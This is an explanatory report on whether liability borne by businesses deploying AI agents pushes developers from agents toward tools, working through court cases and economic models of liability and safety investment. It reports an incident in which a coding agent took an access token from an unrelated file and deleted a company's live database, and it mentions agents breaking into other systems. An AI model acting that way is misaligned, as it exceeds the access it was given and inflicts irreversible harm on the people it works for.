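# Does Liability on Businesses That Deploy AI Agents Change What AI Developers Research?

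## How a deployer's liability could reach a research laboratory

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms someone, the company that trained the underlying model, others that adapted it, and the business that deployed the finished system may all have contributed. The injured person often seeks compensation from the deploying business first, since it is the only one they have dealt with. That business may then try to recover its loss from its suppliers, pay them less, or stop buying from them. This pressure could change what AI companies research, and in particular could turn them away from autonomous agents and toward tools that people direct. Whether it does depends on economics as much as on law.

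The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But lawyers disagree about whether current law would make the creators liable. When an agent misbehaves, the blame might lie with the company that built the model or with the business that used it.

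### The supply chain

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how a model gets from its developer to the business that uses it. The developer creates and trains the model. One or more other firms adapt it to a particular use, typically on rented cloud infrastructure. A business then uses the adapted system in its own operations or to serve its customers. This report follows the European Union's AI Act in calling that business the deployer, though Reed and colleagues use the word for the firms that adapt the model. The system affects the deployer's customers and also third parties who have no contract with the deployer or the developer and may not know that an AI system is involved. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a patient who does not know that the hospital uses AI.

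Developers know a good deal about how their models fail, but not how customers will use them. Deployers know how the models are used but may not know about these failures. The firms in between customise the models for the settings in which harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer.

An incident from April 2026 involved most of the parties. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a coding agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, from Cursor, ran on a Claude model from the developer Anthropic. After a problem with a credential, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. PocketOS, the deployer, bore that loss without anyone having to sue it.

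PocketOS was using an agent, a system that plans and takes actions over several steps with little human approval. A tool answers a question or performs a bounded task while a person decides what to do. Reed and colleagues list what an agent adds to its underlying language model: it chooses how to pursue the user's goal, it can call on other AI systems and software, and it acts directly on the outside world, placing orders or making payments. Agents and tools differ by degree, and Herbosch's definition of agents includes systems that work under some oversight.

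### Where liability lands first

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, consulted a chatbot on Air Canada's website and read in its reply that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought return flights to Toronto for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare, then learned that the airline did not grant it after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

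Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the argument "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". The airline also pointed out that a linked page gave the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

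Moffatt sued only the airline. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the decision mentions no supplier. If there was one, nothing suggests that it paid any of the C$812, a sum hardly worth the legal fees of pursuing it. The chatbot was also a tool, since it only gave information and Moffatt then acted on it. The case is good evidence that a deployer must answer for its system, but it provides no evidence about agents or developers.

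Sometimes the deployer and the developer are the same company, so the deployer's liability falls directly on the developer. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, discusses a German ruling of June 2026 that made Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results, despite its argument that users can check for themselves.

Moffatt won in negligence, the failure to take reasonable care where the law requires it. His claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires proof of a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a loss. For England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group whose earlier statements English judges have adopted, recently produced a non-binding guide to AI liability. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that professionals may be negligent if they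 choose an unsuitable model, fail to check its output, or fail to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

Under the rule of vicarious liability, a business must also pay for an employee's wrong, such as the careless use of an AI system. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin explain in *New tech old law part 2* (2026) that the rule does not extend to the system itself, because software without legal personality cannot commit a wrong. But an organisation remains responsible for a few duties even when it gives the work to somebody else. The taskforce's example is a National Health Service trust that buys a defective diagnostic system. The trust must compensate the injured patient even if the developer was at fault, and may then seek a contribution from the developer.

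A business can often breach a contract without being careless. If a wholesaler promises delivery by Friday and its AI agent orders the wrong goods, the wholesaler has broken its promise, whatever caused the mistake. Regulators can also impose penalties, because a bank or insurer remains responsible for regulated decisions it hands to a machine.

### Four links

For any of this to alter research at the developer, four things must happen.

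1. A claim, a fine or a direct loss costs the deployer money.
2. Some of that cost reaches the developer, through an indemnity (a promise to pay the other party's losses), a lower price or lost sales.
3. The cost is greater for agents than for tools.
4. The developer moves researchers and computing power in response.

Deployers are not always held liable for the harm their agents cause. For example, an agent might break into another company's computers while pursuing an innocent goal. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for software acting on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston whose remarks Stanciuc relays, fears that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. Liability also puts little pressure on a deployer that doesn't have the money to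 pay a judgment.

When the deployer does pay, its contract may prevent it from recovering the cost from the developer. A developer may seek to exclude liability for a customer's particular deployment and make the customer responsible instead, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). A retailer whose agent misprices its stock for a weekend would then have no claim against the developer. It could still demand a discount at renewal or switch developers, if it can tell which models are safer. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) restates the usual economic argument that markets reward safe products, but companies have an incentive to underinvest in safety when buyers cannot find out how likely failures are or what they cost.

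There are good reasons to expect agents to cost deployers more than tools do. Agents can do damage before anyone looks, and their freedom to choose their own means makes their conduct harder to predict. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses that buy such systems, gives examples that include wrongly authorised payments, biased rejections of job applicants and the deletion of a database. But the difference in cost is not certain. In both the Air Canada and the Google rulings, the offending system only supplied information. A human decision-maker does not guarantee a better outcome either, since staff may drift into rubber-stamping, a danger that Reed and colleagues consider clear. A clerk who approves every refund that a tool recommends will issue the same wrong refunds as an agent would.

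Even if agents carry more expected liability than tools, the difference may be too small to change what a business buys. Suppose an agent is worth $1,000 a month to a business and a tool for the same job is worth $600. If expected claims are $150 a month for the agent and $50 for the tool, the business nets $850 from the agent and $550 from the tool, so it buys the agent. Liability alone would reverse that choice only if the gap in expected claims exceeded $400. A developer selling to such businesses therefore has a reason to reduce the expected claims from its agents, but no reason to stop building them.

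### Paying, taking care and changing course

Discussions of liability often conflate three outcomes that the PocketOS incident helps to distinguish. If Anthropic had compensated PocketOS, Anthropic's next agent might still have been exactly the same. If it had trained later models not to use any credential they hadn't been given for the job, its agents would have become safer. Its research direction would have shifted only if it had moved researchers from coding agents to assistants that propose a change and wait for a programmer to make it.

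This shift is the hardest outcome to produce, partly because all four links must hold and partly because a developer has cheaper responses. It can rewrite its contracts, raise its prices, restrict what an agent may do without permission, or spend more on testing and safety training. All of these leave the agent on the market, and some make it more attractive. If better training halved the agent's expected claims in the example above, its value to the business would rise from $850 to $925 a month, and the tool would fall further behind. Liability that makes agents safer may therefore increase the resources that go into them.

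Liability is also harder to pass on to the laboratory for a technical reason: agents and tools are built on the same language models, and research that improves a model's reasoning serves both. A developer could sell fewer agents while hardly changing its laboratory's research.

One proposal to steer the industry toward tools would impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, on companies that create or provide systems combining high autonomy, generality and capability. Systems that lack one of the three would stay under the ordinary fault-based rule, so the law would treat agents and tools differently. Because developers would be directly liable, the scheme would not rely on deployers to pass the cost back. The difference in liability would still have to be large enough to outweigh what developers earn from agents. Ordinary deployer liability must also outweigh those earnings,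 but its cost reaches developers through their contracts with deployers.

### Two rival claims

The optimistic view is that the market passes accident costs back to the developer, whoever is legally liable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) formalizes this view with one model provider and several competing businesses that use its model. Only those businesses bear the cost of accidents. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each business over an access fee. A safer model saves the businesses money, so they will pay more for it, and the provider gains from safety without facing a claim. Making the provider liable leads to a similar result, because it can recover the cost through its fees. (Economists have found more generally that, under certain conditions, it makes no difference which party in a supply chain is liable.) Tsoy finds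 that the provider may still underinvest, because bargaining gives it only part of the benefit that its spending creates. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks and the provider's choice between building an agent and building a tool.

The opposing view is that contracts leave the cost with deployers and work on agents continues unaffected. Clifford Chance finds that suppliers typically offer their software "as is", with narrow indemnities that seldom cover harm an agent causes to third parties. Standard terms exclude the supplier's liability for lost profits and lost data, the losses a defective agent is most likely to cause, and cap its liability for other losses at the fees the customer has paid. Many agreements also make the customer responsible for legal compliance, although the supplier largely controls how the agent behaves. Suppliers release new agentic features faster than the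 contracts change.

The two views are partly compatible. A deployer whose contract bars it from recovering its losses can still decline to renew, and Clifford Chance expects suppliers to improve their terms as adoption grows, much as sellers of online software did. The views differ on whether deployers can foresee the losses when they sign, and whether they have the bargaining power or the alternatives to act on what they foresee. In Tsoy's account, businesses know how safe the model is when they negotiate the fee, but a small company buying a coding agent off the shelf probably does not. Continued investment in agents does not show which view is right, because a developer that bore the whole cost of accidents might keep building agents just as readily as one that bore none, so long as the agents earned more than they cost.

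## When it makes no difference who is sued

The idea that prices carry accident costs back to the developer began with an example in Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), in which a rancher's cattle stray and trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. Adding a third steer to the herd raises the yearly crop damage from $3 to $6. If the rancher is liable, keeping that steer means paying another $3 in damages. If the rancher is not liable, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the steer removed, and keeping it means turning that money down. Either way, keeping the steer costs the rancher $3. The liability rule therefore affects which neighbour ends up richer but not the size of the herd, provided that bargaining costs nothing.

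Hamada (1976), in *Liability rules and income distribution in product liability*, reached a similar result for producers and their customers, who already have a price they can adjust. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, explains it through the "full price" of a product:

P = p + s + r(s)L

Here p is the basic cost of making one unit, s is what the seller spends on making it safe, r(s) is the probability of an injury given that spending, and L is the loss if an injury occurs. If the customer bears the loss, they pay the seller p + s and expect to lose a further r(s)L. If the seller bears the loss, the seller's price rises to P. In both cases, informed customers compare prices with expected injury losses included, so the seller keeps spending on safety until one more dollar would reduce those losses by only a dollar.

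A monopolist would make the same choice. Daughety and Reinganum (2010) show in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* that a monopolist charges more and sells less than competing firms, but has the same reason to take care, because customers will pay a dollar more for each dollar of expected loss it removes.

This is the neutrality result: prices adjust so that it makes no difference which party in a supply chain is liable. It depends on four main premises:

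- Both parties know the risks, including how safe the particular product is.
- They can bargain cheaply.
- Whoever is liable can pay in full.
- Damages equal the whole of the harm.

Harm to the deployer can lower an agent's price without a lawsuit. A company that expects an agent to delete the company's files now and then will pay less for it. Third parties don't buy the agent, so they can't respond to the risk by paying less. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, therefore treats injured strangers separately from injured customers. For harm to strangers, the law must first make somebody pay, and the neutrality result implies that this can be either the deployer or the developer.

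### An agent and a tool

Suppose an agent is worth 100 to a deployer and a tool for the same job is worth 80. On average the agent causes 30 of harm to third parties and the tool causes 5. The developer can supply either at the same cost.

If nobody is liable, the deployer will pay up to 100 for the agent and 80 for the tool, so the developer can charge 20 more for the agent. If the deployer is fully liable, it subtracts the expected harm, which is 30 for the agent and 5 for the tool. It will then pay only 70 for the agent and 75 for the tool, so the agent must sell for 5 less. If the developer is liable instead, the deployer will again pay up to 100 or 80, but the developer's price must include 30 or 5 to cover claims. That leaves the developer 70 from the agent and 75 from the tool, the same as when the deployer is liable.

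Under either form of liability, the agent's advantage over the tool falls by 25, the difference in their expected harm. This reverses the choice here only because the agent's extra value, 20, is smaller. The developer's earnings may reflect only part of this change, however. If the two companies split the gains from each sale equally, the agent earns the developer 10 more than the tool without liability and 2.5 less with it. An equal split halves the effect of liability on the developer's earnings, but the tool still becomes the more profitable choice.

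If the victims could bargain freely too, as Coase imagined, no liability would be necessary. Switching from the agent to the tool would save them 25 and cost the deployer 20, so they could pay the deployer 22 to switch and both sides would gain. But the people an agent might harm are scattered and seldom know in advance that they will be harmed, so liability has to give the deployer the reason to switch that their payment would have given.

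Legal costs mean that it can matter slightly who is sued. When the injured party is the customer, Daughety and Reinganum find that leaving the loss with the customer is cheaper than making the seller liable, because the price already gives the seller a reason to take care and nobody has to hire a lawyer. A deployer and its developer can save legal costs in a similar way. A third party may have to sue the deployer, but the deployer can pass the cost on to the developer when they next negotiate fees, without a second lawsuit. The fact that deployers rarely sue developers is therefore weak evidence that developers escape the cost.

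### Deployers that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when the liable party can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Someone with $30,000 in assets loses $30,000 whether the judgment is for $30,000 or $100,000. Such a party will take up risky activities too readily and spend too little on precautions, because it bears only part of the expected cost of the harm. It stops adding precautions when another dollar spent on them would reduce its own expected loss by just a dollar, and it calculates that loss from its assets, y, even though the victims stand to lose the full harm, h.

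The agent's expected harm of 30 might be a 1% chance of a loss of 3,000, and the tool's expected harm of 5 might be a 1% chance of a loss of 500. A deployer with assets of 1,500 could pay for all of the loss from the tool's accident but only half of the loss from the agent's. It therefore deducts 15 for the agent and 5 for the tool, which leaves 85 and 75, and buys the agent. With these figures, any deployer with assets below 2,500 prefers the agent, even one that could pay four-fifths of the loss from the agent's accident.

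Insurance does not automatically solve the problem. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for the $70,000 that the injurer could never have lost, so even someone who dislikes risk may reasonably refuse to buy it. When injurers do insure, they bear more of the expected cost of the activity, which discourages them from taking it up needlessly. How insurance affects their care depends on whether the insurer can observe that care. An insurer could easily check whether a deployer's agent needs approval for payments above a certain size, and set the premium accordingly. Checking whether the employee who gives the approval reads what the agent proposes would be much harder.

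The negligence rule reduces the effect on precautions. An injurer who takes reasonable care is not liable, so one whose assets fall somewhat short of the harm may still find care worth taking, though a very poor injurer will not. The rule does not prevent excessive activity in either case, because a careful injurer pays nothing for the accidents that still occur.

### Risks that deployers misjudge or cannot see

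A solvent deployer may underestimate the danger. If it believes that agents and tools each cause half as much harm as they really do, it values them at 85 and 77.5 and buys the agent. Underestimating both harms by a little over a fifth is enough to reverse the choice. In this case it matters who is sued, because a strictly liable developer that knows the risk will add 30 to the price of the agent and 5 to the price of the tool. The agent then costs 25 more than the tool but is worth only 20 more to the deployer, which can choose correctly without estimating the harm itself. The developer still has to estimate it, however, and may not know whether its agent will be scheduling meetings or approving loans.

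Geistfeld describes two reviews of the psychological research on how consumers judge product risks. One review found that consumers usually overestimate the risks, and the other found that they usually underestimate them. The reviewers agreed that people overestimate risks brought to their attention. Geistfeld finds the case for underestimation more persuasive, since most people have used most products without an accident. The research concerns consumers, and a bank's procurement department may judge risks better. If a widely reported failure made deployers overestimate the danger of agents, the swing toward tools would exceed 25.

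Sometimes the deployer knows the average risk of agents but cannot tell a safer model from a riskier one. Suppose the developer could spend 4 per customer on testing that would reduce the agent's expected harm from 30 to 15. If a liable deployer could see the improvement, it would pay 85 for the agent instead of 70, and the developer would gain 11 after paying for the tests. If the deployer cannot see it, the price stays at 70 and the developer loses the 4 it spent on testing. Shavell's survey concludes that sellers in this position take no care unless they are liable themselves.

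When deployers cannot see whether an agent has been tested, who is liable can affect whether the developer's research favors agents or tools. If the deployer is liable, the agent sells for 70 and the tool for 75, so the developer does better by selling tools. Making the agent safer would not raise its price, because deployers cannot see the testing. If the developer is liable, it tests the agent, pays 15 in claims and 4 for the tests, and keeps 81 of the 100 that the agent brings in, so it does better by selling the agent. The outcome depends on the chosen numbers, but the example shows that a push toward tools can result from buyers being badly informed.

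A deployer that does not know how safe an agent is might find out by demanding a warranty. Geistfeld relates an argument that a seller with an unsafe product cannot afford to promise full compensation, so buyers can infer that a product with a full warranty is safe. But Shavell points out that buyers who underestimate the risk will regard the warranty as overpriced and choose the cheaper product without it. Buyers also learn slowly from experience. In Geistfeld's example, an unsafe product doubles the chance of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and a customer could use it for years without noticing. A large deployer whose agent handles a million transactions a month could detect such a difference if it kept good records.

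Even well-informed deployers may ignore the difference if they are insured. If a deployer's policy covers all claims and the premium is the same for agents and tools, the deployer again compares 100 with 80. Geistfeld makes this point about consumers with health insurance, whose premiums seldom depend on what they buy.

### Harm that goes uncharged

Many victims never sue. In Shavell's analysis, a victim goes to court only when the loss exceeds the cost of suing, so an agent that overcharges 100,000 customers by $2 each may cost its deployer nothing. Other victims never discover what harmed them. If half of all harm leads to claims, the deployer values the agent at 85 and the tool at 77.5, the same as a deployer that underestimates the risk by half. But here moving liability to the developer doesn't help, because the developer would also face only half the claims. The standard remedy is to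 increase damages in the cases that succeed. If injurers pay only half the time, doubling the damages restores the full expected cost.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, object that economists had treated injurers who escape a lawsuit and injurers who cannot pay as the same problem. The two affect the choice between agents and tools differently. An insolvent deployer avoids paying only the part of a loss that exceeds its assets, so insolvency favours whichever system causes rare disasters. Missing lawsuits favour whichever system causes small or untraceable losses, which could be the tool. If nobody sued over the tool's mistakes but everyone sued over the agent's, a solvent deployer would value the tool at 80 and the agent at 70, and the pressure toward tools would be stronger than the harm justifies.

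Even a victim who sues may recover less than the whole loss, because some legal doctrines limit damages or exclude improbable kinds of harm. Each of these reduces the swing, and the negligence rule can reduce it much further. Suppose reasonable care means employing a reviewer, at a cost of 6 for the agent and 1 for the tool. A careful deployer then owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. It compares 94 for the agent with 79 for the tool and buys the agent, while the victims bear the remaining harm. Shavell notes in his survey that negligence law generally regulates how carefully people do something but not how much of it they do. A court could close part of this gap by holding that it was careless to use an agent at all where a tool would have done. It would then need to know what the tool would have achieved, which is harder to prove than the absence of a reviewer.

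### Making the developer pay the shortfall

*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) analyses whether manufacturers should pay for the harm users do to others when the users cannot, with guns as the main example. In the model, competing manufacturers choose how safe to make a product, and users choose how many units to buy and how carefully to use them. Buyers can see how safe the product is, and manufacturers can always pay.

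If users can pay damages too, Hay and Spier find that users alone should be liable. Users will then handle the product carefully, pay extra for worthwhile safety features, and buy the right amount. Suing the manufacturer adds no benefit, which is the neutrality result applied to harm suffered by outsiders.

If users cannot pay in full, the best form of strict liability is what Hay and Spier call residual-manufacturer liability, in which users pay what they can and the manufacturer pays the rest. The deployer with assets of 1,500 would still expect to pay 15 for the agent's accidents, and the developer would expect to pay the other 15. The agent is worth 85 to the deployer, but the developer keeps only 70 after covering its share, so the tool is again the better product to sell. The deployer still supervises the agent as if the worst possible loss were 1,500 rather than 3,000. Making the developer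 pay everything would weaken supervision further, because the deployer would then have no liability to avoid.

The argument is weaker when users differ. In one of Hay and Spier's examples, a product costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine per cent of users cause no harm and value it at $12.99. The remaining 1% cause $300 of harm each, value the product at $310.01 and have no money to pay damages. If only users are liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys. If the manufacturer must cover the damages users can't pay, the average harm of $3 raises the price to $13, and the harmless users stop buying. The manufacturer must then charge $310, which the harmful users are still willing to pay. They go on causing the same harm, while the other 99% lose the benefit of the product.

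A developer that charged one price for an agent could face the same difficulty. Businesses that use it to sort their own documents would help pay for the harm caused by businesses that let it move other people's money. But Hay and Spier find that if the dangerous users are more sensitive to price, residual liability drives them out first and works better than user liability alone. The risk of losing harmless users is probably smaller for AI than for guns, because a developer that runs an agent on its own servers can charge more for access to payment systems or refuse that access, while a manufacturer loses control of a gun when it sells it.

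Differences in wealth cause another distortion. If the price included the manufacturer's liability for insolvent users, a solvent user would pay for accidents twice, once in the price and again when sued. In the model, manufacturers respond by offering solvent users a separate product without that surcharge, but with more safety features than are worth having. Residual liability is still the better rule if enough users are insolvent. Hay and Spier leave out litigation costs, and say that the shortfall must be large enough to justify them. They also leave open how far along a chain of suppliers liability should extend. This is a serious gap for AI, where several companies may have adapted a model before the deployer receives it. A developer could also be judgment-proof, especially if it is a small laboratory, though even a large one might be unable to pay after a catastrophe.

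### Large and small deployers

The theory predicts that a large solvent deployer will pass much of its expected liability back to the developer through the price, whoever the victim sues. Such a company has assets at risk, can afford to test models and buys enough that the developer will respond to its demands. For such a deployer, making the developer liable as well should change little, except where testing fails to reveal how safe a model is. The deployer still passes back only the cost of harm for which it expects to pay. Harm for which victims never sue, or can't recover compensation because the deployer was careful, affects neither company's decisions.

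A small deployer is likely to buy agents too readily and supervise them too little. It is also less likely than a large company to insure fully, and less able to discover that it has underestimated the risk. The developer can therefore learn little from a small deployer's purchases about the harm the agents do. Residual liability would change the developer's incentives most for these customers. A large company could also avoid the cost of liability by paying a small contractor to run the agent, much as firms in other industries have moved hazardous work to small companies.

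The mix of customers then determines which product earns more. Suppose the developer can afford to develop only one of the two and can charge each customer its full value. Large deployers will pay 70 for the agent, small ones with assets of 1,500 will pay 85, and both will pay 75 for the tool. The agent earns more once small deployers make up over a third of the customers, even though every large deployer would prefer the tool.

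## Models of AI developers and the firms that build on them

The neutrality result is about who pays for accidents, but who prevents them is a separate question with AI, because the developer and the deployer can both make the same model safer. Tsoy gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency can pay the developer for a model with more safety training, or it can train the model further on its own data. If the agency responds to higher liability by training the model itself, the developer may lose some revenue and still have no reason to change its research.

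Two game-theoretic models describe how developers and deployers divide safety work. In Tsoy's model, greater liability for deployers can leave the developer's safety effort unchanged. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak safety requirement for the firms that adapt an AI model can reduce the developer's safety effort. Both assume that the firm that adapts the AI model also deploys it.

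### How the developer earns money from safety

Tsoy's game has four steps:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. It negotiates an access fee with each deployer separately.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add.
4. The deployers compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

Only the deployers pay for accidents. A deployer's cost per unit of output is

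c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the developer's level of safety training and k is the deployer's. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the developer's general training carries over to the deployer's particular task. The accident penalty, b, sets the size of the costs that training can reduce, and higher fines or damages for avoidable accidents raise it. The parameter β determines how quickly training reduces those costs, and a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. The developer starts at a baseline level of 1 and pays λ_p for each further unit of n, while the deployer pays λ for each unit of k.

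The developer and the deployer negotiate a fee that divides what the deployer gains from using the model, after subtracting the accident costs and safety training the deployer expects to pay for. The developer's share, φ, represents its bargaining power. If the developer's training saves each of eight deployers $10,000 and φ is one half, each fee rises by $5,000, and the developer collects an extra $40,000 even though nobody could have sued it.

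But the training saved the deployers $80,000 in total. If it had cost $50,000, the developer would have turned it down, even though the companies as a group would have gained overall. Together, the deployers would be willing to cover the difference, but each negotiates alone, after the developer has decided.

### Why a larger penalty may not move the developer

A deployer keeps adding training until another unit would cost as much as it saves. This happens when the total, k + n^ρ, reaches

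k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where A is the rate at which the deployer's profit falls as its unit cost rises. The deployer makes up whatever part of k_m the developer has not supplied. If the developer has supplied all of it, the deployer does no training.

Tsoy's Theorem 5.2 gives the developer's choice as the smaller of two levels, n_s and n_b, or as the baseline of 1 if that smaller level is below 1. When deployers pay a flat subscription on top of computing costs, the two levels are

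n_s = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

n_b = (mφρβbA/λ_p)^(1/(1+ρβ))

where m is the number of deployers. The developer chooses n_s if the deployers do some safety training themselves, and n_b if they leave it all to the developer. The accident penalty b appears only in n_b.

While deployers are doing their own training, another unit of work by the developer prevents no accidents, because each deployer does one unit less and the total stays at k_m. Each deployer saves λ, the price of the training it no longer has to do, which does not depend on how much an accident costs. Once deployers have stopped training, further work by the developer does prevent accidents, so its value depends on b.

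A numerical example shows the size of the effect. With eight deployers, β equal to 1, ρ and φ both equal to 0.5, and both training costs equal to 1, n_s is (8 × 0.5 × 0.5)², or 4. If b then quadruples, the product Ab rises from 25 to 100.

| | Ab = 25 | Ab = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's level, n | 4 | 4 |
| Its contribution to each deployer's total, √n | 2 | 2 |
| Each deployer's own training, k | 3 | 8 |
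| Total training | 5 | 10 |
| Accident costs per deployer | 5 | 10 |
| Accident costs plus own training, per deployer | 8 | 18 |

The larger penalty raises each deployer's costs by 10, which lowers the fee each one pays the developer by 5. With eight deployers, the developer loses 40 in all, but it still keeps its safety training at level 4. Moving up to level 9 would save each deployer one unit of training, but the developer would recover only half of each saving, or 4 in total, and the move would cost it another 5.

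The result changes if the developer has many more customers. With 80 deployers and the same stakes for each, the developer does all the training, and quadrupling Ab raises the training level from about 63 to about 159. Major developers have far more than 80 business customers, which suggests they would respond to b.

However, the model may overstate how easily one company's work replaces the other's. Tsoy's formula adds the two kinds of training together, so enough of one can always make up for a lack of the other. In practice, a bank can limit the payments its agent makes, which the developer could not easily do for it, but that limit would not teach the agent to leave other people's passwords alone. If only the developer can prevent some accidents, a larger penalty could make it do more even while its customers take their own precautions.

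Tsoy extends the model to unequal deployers by adding up what each contributes to the developer's revenue. In this version, the developer responds to penalties on deployers that do no training themselves. The deployers whose liability would do most to change the developer's behaviour are therefore likely to be small companies that buy an agent off the shelf. Such companies are also the most likely to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay damages.

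### Strong customers and rival developers

In this model, customers with more bargaining power get lower fees but also less safety training, because the developer keeps less of the value of that training. With the figures above and Ab at 25, a developer with a quarter of the bargaining power does no safety training beyond the baseline, while one with all of it would go to level 16, which maximises the companies' combined profits given how the deployers behave.

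The finished product is equally safe in each case, since the deployers bring the total to 5. But safety costs more when each deployer does the work separately. At level 4, the developer spends 3 and the eight deployers spend 24 between them. At level 16, the developer would spend 15 and the deployers 8, which is 4 less in total.

The form of the fee also matters. Developers often charge by the token, a small unit of text, so customers pay more when they use the model more. A higher charge per token raises the deployer's unit cost, and the deployer loses business to competitors as a result. Each dollar the developer collects therefore costs the deployer more than a dollar. If the eight deployers' products are half-interchangeable, the developer's level falls from 4 to about 2.7.

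Competition between developers has little effect on their training. A deployer that could switch to another developer pays a lower fee, but it will still pay the same extra amount for a given improvement in safety. Tsoy has to assume that switching is difficult, since otherwise the developers would compete away all their earnings. Competition between deployers does more to encourage safety training, because a deployer that reduces its accident costs can take customers from its rivals. Deployers therefore generally do more safety training than would maximise the industry's combined profits.

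### Making the developer liable

Tsoy also considers the case where the developer is liable for accidents. If the law divides a fixed amount of liability between the developer and the deployers, the division changes the fee but not the amount of training or anyone's profits, consistent with the neutrality result.

In this version, the two companies negotiate the deployer's training as well as the fee. A liable developer has a reason to insist on that training, because a deployer that was no longer liable would otherwise do less of it. The result therefore assumes that the contract can control what the deployer does, although some precautions would be as hard for a developer to check as for an insurer.

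Adding new liability is different from dividing up existing liability. It makes avoidable accidents more expensive, which encourages training, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, so the companies produce less and have less reason to invest. The net effect depends on b multiplied by the deployer's margin, which is roughly the most a customer would pay for a unit minus the cost of producing it.

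Suppose the margin is 0.5 and b is 0.02, so their product is 0.01. If new liability raises b by 0.01 and lowers the margin by 0.05, the product rises to 0.0135 and the companies train more. If the liability lowers the margin by the same 0.05 but raises b by only 0.001, because training could prevent few of the accidents the liability covers, the product falls to 0.00945 and the companies train less.

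Total training can rise without the developer doing more of it. As long as the deployers do some training, the developer's own level stays at n_s, which does not depend on the penalty. A newly liable developer would write a contract that requires more training from its customers.

### A weak rule that makes models less safe

Laufer and colleagues study minimum safety requirements rather than accident costs. Their developer, which they call the generalist, first brings a model to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it to a particular field, such as health care, and can raise that level. In the simplest version, the developer's cost is the square of the level it reaches, the specialist's cost is the square of the amount it adds, and the product earns revenue equal to its final level of safety.

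If the two companies share revenue equally and there is no rule, the developer raises the product's safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25. Each earns 0.1875 after costs. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 it reaches without the rule. The developer can stop working on safety. The specialist then has to raise safety from zero to 0.49 at a cost of 0.24, which its half of the revenue, 0.245, barely covers. The developer also receives 0.245 but has no costs, so its profit rises by almost a third, while the product is slightly less safe than it was before the rule.

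Without the rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety the developer reaches, so any cut by the developer lowers the safety of the final product and the revenue they share. The rule guarantees that the specialist will make up the difference. Laufer and colleagues compare the developer's contribution to a base camp, which the developer can set lower on the mountain because it knows how high the specialist has to climb.

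In this example, a requirement of 0.38 does more harm than one of 0.49 because safety falls to 0.38. Requirements below 0.375 have no effect because the developer earns more by carrying on as before. A requirement above 0.5 makes the product safer, but the developer still shifts work to the specialist. If the product must reach a safety level of 0.6, the developer contributes only about 0.05.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with quadratic costs like these, some weak requirement will lower safety however the companies divide the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it. They also solve the example for the case where the companies agree on the division before investing. A requirement of 0.49 again lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49, but the developer does nearly as much as before and takes about 88% of the revenue.

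Setting requirements for both companies can avoid the problem. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, and they share revenue equally, each company earns 0.25, more than it would without a rule. Even without a rule, each would be willing to do more if it could trust the other to do the same.

How far this applies to liability depends on the legal rule. Benjamin Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not show whether policymakers should use liability, audits, taxes or something else. Strict liability for deployers is closer to the accident penalty in Tsoy's model, because every accident costs the deployer money. Negligence is closer to a minimum requirement, because a deployer that takes reasonable care owes nothing.

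The resemblance is closest if courts judge care by results. A hospital that must keep an AI system's errors below a certain rate has to compensate for a worse model. But if courts only require a doctor to review each output, the hospital can do the same review whether the model is good or bad, so the developer cannot count on it to make up for the developer's lack of effort.

### Why the models disagree

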